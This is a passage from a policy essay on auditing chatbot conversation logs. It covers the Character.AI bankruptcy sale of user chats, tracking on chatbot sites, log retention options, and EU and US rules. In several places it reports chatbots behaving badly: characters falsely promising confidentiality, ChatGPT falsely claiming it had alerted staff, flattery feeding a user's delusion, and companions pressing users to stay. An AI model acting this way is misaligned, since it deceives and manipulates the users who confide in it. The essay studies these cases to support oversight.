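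OpenAI could run such an audit on its own copy of the same 20 million conversations by applying its own classifiers and publishing the totals. Nobody else would have to read the chats. Outsiders would have to trust OpenAI's labels unless a court or regulator let an independent reviewer check a sample.

### Character.AI's chat histories for sale

Character.AI's records are better suited to studying influence over time. Its users talk with characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). An auditor could use those histories to see how a character responded to hundreds of goodbyes from one person, and whether that person stayed longer each time.

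Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to a Justice Department filing reported by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, it had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm that they attributed to its chatbots.

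The department's bankruptcy office made that filing on 27 October to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on which personal data a company may sell and on what terms. The office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal data if the company was sold, but Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office wanted to know what earlier versions had told users.

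The chatbot had given users a different impression. When someone asked whether it would share their conversations, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission", and called itself "a safe, confidential space". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist, which told testers that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". Like ChatGPT's claim to have alerted OpenAI's staff about Brooks, these promises were empty, because a character has no control over the company's database. They may also have encouraged users to confide more. To find out, an auditor would need the stored chats to compare what people disclosed before and after such a promise.

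On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment, and the department's bankruptcy office had selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. Nguyen (2026) announced the choice for Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe*. Thompson must report to the court before any sale.

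Meanwhile, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had offered $10 million for the app and its user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge accepted the offer as the opening bid on condition that the company identify them. It named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

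Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026) sets out their case. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete chats on request.

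Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least nine million of the US accounts were probably dormant. Their owners may have stopped using the app long ago and may not know that the company still has their chats.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Even if the whole bid were for adults' US accounts, and nothing for the brand, the apps or the AI models, it would come to about $1.70 per account. By comparison, Karnam and colleagues asked their donors' permission and paid them $5 each for their ChatGPT histories.

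Character.AI describes the deal as "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The new owner will run the platform and receive the chats so that people can keep using their accounts. The deal excludes under-18s' accounts and data, which meets one of the states' main demands. But it can exclude only the children the company has identified, so the data of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still be included. The buyer says it is committed to high privacy standards, but users would be safer if the court made specific duties a condition of the sale. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expected to complete it around 31 December.

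No one in the bankruptcy is responsible for studying how the characters affected their users. The ombudsman advises on privacy, and the buyer wants a working business. The buyer could commission an audit, but would have the same commercial reasons as the previous owner to avoid an embarrassing result.

### Other companies on the page

Chats can also reach third parties while the user is still typing. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites and sent each the same message, "pregnancy test near me". They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompt, the reply, the conversation's web address and the user's identity, including encoded and scrambled versions.

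Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one outside company. Three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the exact prompt and readable parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session-replay service, which records what appears on a page so the site's owner can later watch how people used it. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to display a map.

Fifteen sites, including ChatGPT and Character.AI, exposed the conversation's web address or identifier to third parties. Anyone with the address can read the chat if the user has made it public; otherwise, usually only the account holder can open it. An identifier also lets an advertising company link several pieces of information to the same conversation.

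Private modes, which work like a browser's incognito window, reduced this tracking substantially. Only seven of the 20 chatbots offered one; Genspark, SeaArt, ChatOn and Character.AI did not. Jazlan and colleagues tested one prompt per chat in Chrome, which, unlike Safari and Firefox, did not block trackers, so other users may have faced more or less tracking. They also could not determine from the results what the outside companies did with the data.

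These copies are nearly useless for an audit, since they are incomplete and the companies holding them have no reason to check a chatbot's conduct. But they weaken a promise to delete chats, because deleting a conversation from the chatbot's servers does not by itself remove the text that Clarity received.

### Who should keep the logs, and for how long

A provider could delete chats quickly, give them to an independent custodian, leave them with the user, or keep only the labels and counts that its classifiers produce.

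| Option | Audits it permits | Audits it prevents | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider deletes chats after a short period, such as 30 days | Counts of current patterns; checks of recent labels | Investigation of harm discovered later; study of slow changes | Court orders and leaks, but only for recent chats |
| Independent custodian keeps chats for years | Complete histories; new questions about old chats; checks on the provider's figures | Few, if the sample is large enough | A large, sensitive archive |
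| Only the user keeps the chats | Data donation; a user's own complaint or lawsuit | Reliable estimates of prevalence | Loss or theft of the user's copy |
| Provider keeps only labels and counts | Trends in patterns it already looks for | Discovery of new patterns; checks of old labels | Labels attached to named users |

Short retention would have left little time to investigate the Brooks case. Brooks confronted ChatGPT on 24 May 2025 and sued in November. If his chats had been deleted after 30 days and he had kept no copy, the last of the evidence would have disappeared in June. Under the same limit, if a chatbot changed someone's beliefs over 12 weeks, an auditor who arrived at the end would see only about the last four weeks of chats.

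An independent custodian could solve this without keeping everybody's chats. It could keep the full histories of one user in 1,000, chosen at random, which would be 12,000 people for a service with 12 million users. If a companion pressed 1% of users to stay, the auditor would expect about 120 of them in the sample and could estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if a problem affected one user in 10,000, the sample would have a 30% chance of including nobody affected.

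The custodian would need legal protection as well as good security. Its contract would have to prevent the provider's creditors from selling the chats, but a court could still order the custodian to hand them over. People in the sample should know about this arrangement, although some might then write less freely. If they could refuse, those who stayed might differ from other users, as in studies of donated logs.

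If chats are left with users, a bankrupt company has no archive to sell. This approach has the same weaknesses as data donation, and users could also lose their chats or edit them before sharing them. To make edits detectable, the provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each chat, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

Labels and counts are enough for statistics like those OpenAI published in October 2025, and differential privacy could protect the totals. But once the text is deleted, nobody can correct the labels. If a company later measured its classifier's precision and recall, it could adjust last year's count only by assuming that the classifier had made mistakes at the same rates then, and nobody could check that assumption. Labels can also be as sensitive as the chats. The risk scores that Character.AI assigned to its users were part of the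 data the states wanted to protect. A provider that chooses this option should therefore keep totals and delete the labels for individuals.

A provider can combine these options, for example by deleting most chats after a month, publishing regular totals and placing a small random sample of histories with a custodian. Custody might also suit the children's chats that Character.AI has excluded from its sale. Deleting those chats would protect privacy but destroy much of the evidence of what the characters told the children. A custodian could keep the chats sealed until any lawsuits and investigations were over, then delete them.

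## Access by law: ChatGPT in the European Union and companion rules in the United States

Regulators and researchers can sometimes get evidence about a chatbot without waiting for a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. The most important European Union (EU) law for this is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties.

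ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That is more than three times the DSA threshold, and up from 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search (PYMNTS, *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT*, 2025), so ChatGPT's total number of users in the EU is probably higher.

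### The duties that bear on private influence

OpenAI must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, public health and users' mental well-being. It must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might qualify, in which case OpenAI would have had to consider the risk to users before release, though it would still have chosen its own tests. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University writes that the Commission will be able to require protective measures inside the app, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

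An outside firm must audit OpenAI's compliance with the DSA every year. OpenAI selects the firm (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The auditor would ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk to mental well-being, and might answer without reading any chats. The first platforms the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their audit reports about 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear around the end of March 2028.

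OpenAI must also publish a repository of the adverts it runs. It began showing adverts in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. They appear as "sponsored" cards beneath the answers and match the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to make OpenAI publish these hints, because they would show whether a company can ask for its adverts to be shown to people describing health symptoms. OpenAI could object that the DSA requires it to disclose how an advert targets groups of people, whereas the hints describe conversations.

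The repository will contain adverts but not ordinary answers. If ChatGPT promoted a sponsor's product within an answer, as the chatbot in the Princeton bookshop did, the repository would include the promotion only if OpenAI recorded it as an advert.

OpenAI must also offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling, which could give auditors a baseline. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory and using a temporary chat might satisfy this rule. A tester could then ask the same question with and without memory and compare the answers. But ChatGPT would still adapt to whatever the person revealed earlier in the same conversation.

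### A request for conversations about back pain

The DSA also lets "vetted researchers" obtain data that a company does not publish. Suppose a researcher at a Dutch university suspects that ChatGPT steers people with back pain away from physiotherapy and towards food supplements. She applies for data in February 2027.

She must first show that she meets the conditions in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. Her project must help to detect or understand a systemic risk in the EU, or to assess what the company does about one. The list of risks includes public health, but she would need to explain why poor advice about back pain is a systemic risk.

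Next, she must decide what to ask for. OpenAI should publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue need not be complete. She may request data missing from it, if she can guess that the data exists. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an imbalance between platforms, which know what data they hold, and researchers, who do not.

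The best evidence might be the results of OpenAI's own experiments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, includes A/B test results among the data that researchers can request. If an A/B test randomly assigned users to two versions of ChatGPT, and the newer version recommended supplements in 30% of conversations about back pain while the older one did so in only 10%, a researcher could attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the update. Without that comparison, the 30% figure would not show steering.

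She might also request the complete histories of 2,000 users who had asked about back pain, to look for gradual changes. This part of the request is harder to defend, because she may ask only for data that are necessary and proportionate. Full histories would include conversations about divorces, debts and other illnesses.

She can apply through the Dutch regulator, which makes an initial assessment. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision because OpenAI's European business is in Ireland. It should decide within 80 working days, so an application on 1 February would get an answer by late May, or later if the regulator needs more time.

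A request for data may well be refused. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that researchers submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told the researchers that they had failed on five of seven counts.

Few precedents existed in the first half of 2026. Some time after February, the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* noted that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data. In May, officials met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The regulator could also face a long queue. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* describes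 a survey in which 103 researchers expected to make 602 requests in the first year.

If the regulator approves the application, it sends OpenAI a formal request, and OpenAI can ask for changes. OpenAI could reply that the data do not exist or that encryption prevents it from reading them. A company that had sealed its chats the way Google seals Recorder transcripts might have a valid reason to refuse. Commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, so those from before the application would normally be gone by the time the regulator decided.

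The researcher would probably work in a secure environment, where she could analyse the data but not take them away. OpenAI should also give her documentation, including a log of changes to the system, because the company can make changes during the period she is studying. Pierri and colleagues cite an earlier collaboration between Meta and outside academics. A later study found that this research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm.

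Even if the researcher got everything she asked for, she might not be able to show what patients did. The chats would show how often ChatGPT recommended supplements, and an A/B test could show why. But someone who cancels a physiotherapy appointment may never tell ChatGPT. To learn about such cancellations, she could survey a separate group of people who donate their logs, though they might differ from the users in OpenAI's data.

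Unlike data donation, this procedure does not require each user to agree to share their conversations. It can therefore cover people who would refuse to donate, but it also lets a researcher study someone's medical worries without asking them. The researcher could reduce the intrusion by having a classifier label the conversations and reading only a small sample to check the labels.

### Whether the law covers ordinary chat

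All of this assumes that the DSA's extra duties cover the conversations she wants, which is uncertain. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT sometimes does this, but it also answers from what its model learned in training. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" and claims powers to investigate its functions and, "where applicable, any related system". It remains unclear whether the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

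Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* for covering both. They write that a model trained on much of the internet meets the same need as a search engine, even if it visits no websites when it answers. They would also count all ChatGPT users towards the threshold, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search.

Joan Barata, a specialist in platform regulation, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Bassini also considers it an open question whether the Commission will apply the rules to those features or to the whole service. The Commission has separated a service's features before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

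OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of these systems, which would cover it without stretching the definition of search. The argument is fairly strong when a conversation mixes chat and search, because the same chatbot interprets the question, decides whether to search and writes the answer. It is weaker when someone discusses a quarrel with ChatGPT and never triggers a search.

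Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. At that rate, if a person with back pain received 40 replies over a month, about 18 would involve a search. A researcher with access only to those 18 might miss a reply that talked the person out of physiotherapy, and could not follow how the advice developed.

The same right does not cover most companion apps, because it applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated.

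### Why public data help little

Researchers also have a separate right to publicly accessible data, for which they apply directly to the company and do not need to belong to a university. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán tells researchers to consider this route before they apply for vetted status. It can be very useful on a social network. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of a library of public posts.

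Much less of ChatGPT is public. Anyone with the link can open a conversation that a user has shared, but Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT has no public directory of these links. It does have a searchable collection of custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users have given special instructions or knowledge. The researcher could search it for custom GPTs that offer advice on back pain, but she couldn't read what they told their users. She could pose as a patient and test them, but any user can do that without a special right.

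Even this easier route has met resistance. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques has no user threshold, so it can apply to a small companion app as well as to ChatGPT. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An enforcer must establish four things, each of which is harder to establish without access to the conversation.

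| What the enforcer must prove | Evidence other than the user's chat | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Simulated-user tests, the system's instructions, staff messages | A short test may not reproduce a long relationship |
| The aim or effect was to distort behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Internal documents, experiments on users | An experiment gives an average, not one person's experience |
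| This led someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made | An experiment with a control group | The real user has no control group |
| The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | Medical or financial records, complaints | Other events may explain the harm |

Because the ban covers techniques that are "reasonably likely" to cause harm, an enforcer does not have to wait until someone has suffered. Nor does it have to prove that the company aimed to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. So a company cannot escape the ban just by showing that nobody wanted users to come to harm. It could still dispute whether the technique was "purposefully" manipulative if the AI's behaviour emerged from training and no employee had asked for it.

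In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps' replies to goodbyes, even the most effective reply kept people only 82 seconds longer on average than a neutral goodbye. An enforcer would struggle to call that significant harm without evidence that such delays add up to something serious, such as lost sleep over months. Significant harm would be similarly hard to show in the bookshop experiment, where people got at worst a less suitable e-book.

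In the case of Allan Brooks, by contrast, the harm was serious and the transcript was complete, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's flattery was a fault in training and that other causes contributed to his delusion.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The enforcer does not have to identify a manipulative technique, but must still prove that the system distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability, so this ban may not protect many of the people most attached to a companion.

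### Companion laws in California and New York

American states have chosen narrower rules that are easier to apply. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and most of California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws focus on preventing suicide and reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

| | California (SB 243, as enacted in 2025) | New York |
|---|---|---|
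| Suicide and self-harm | Operator needs a protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services, and must publish its details | Operator needs a protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Telling users it is an AI | Required if a reasonable person could take it for a human | Required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing one |
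| Extra rules for minors | Reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and measures against sexual content, if the operator knows the user is a minor | None in this law |
| Regular reports | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

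California will require operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and to describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the state will publish the data. Users will lose little privacy, but the count of referrals will be hard to interpret. Two companies could each report 4,000 referrals, with no false alarms, even if one had detected 80% of 5,000 conversations about suicide and the other only 20% of 20,000. The first company would have missed 1,000 conversations and the second 16,000.

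SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but nobody outside the company has to check the results. An early draft would have required regular third-party audits and made operators report how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. That figure would have measured the chatbot's behavior, whereas the number of referrals depends heavily on what users write.

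The early draft also addressed influence more directly. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. That rule might have covered a companion that answers a goodbye by hinting at something worth staying for. Neither the enacted law nor New York's has such a rule, so an operator could comply with both and still press every adult user to stay.

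Reminders that a companion is not human also do little against the kind of steering Brooks experienced. New York's rule would have given him about five notices a day at 14 hours of daily use, but he already knew he was talking to an AI.

Californians can use their right to sue only if they know that something went wrong. Some families will find out from a chat log after a suicide attempt, but someone who never noticed the influence has no reason to call a lawyer. New York's attorney general can test an app without a complaint or access to anyone's private chats. Investigators could open 100 accounts, mention suicidal thoughts in different ways on each, and count how often the companion referred them to a crisis service. If it did so 80 times, they could estimate its referral rate for such messages at 80%, give or take about eight percentage points.
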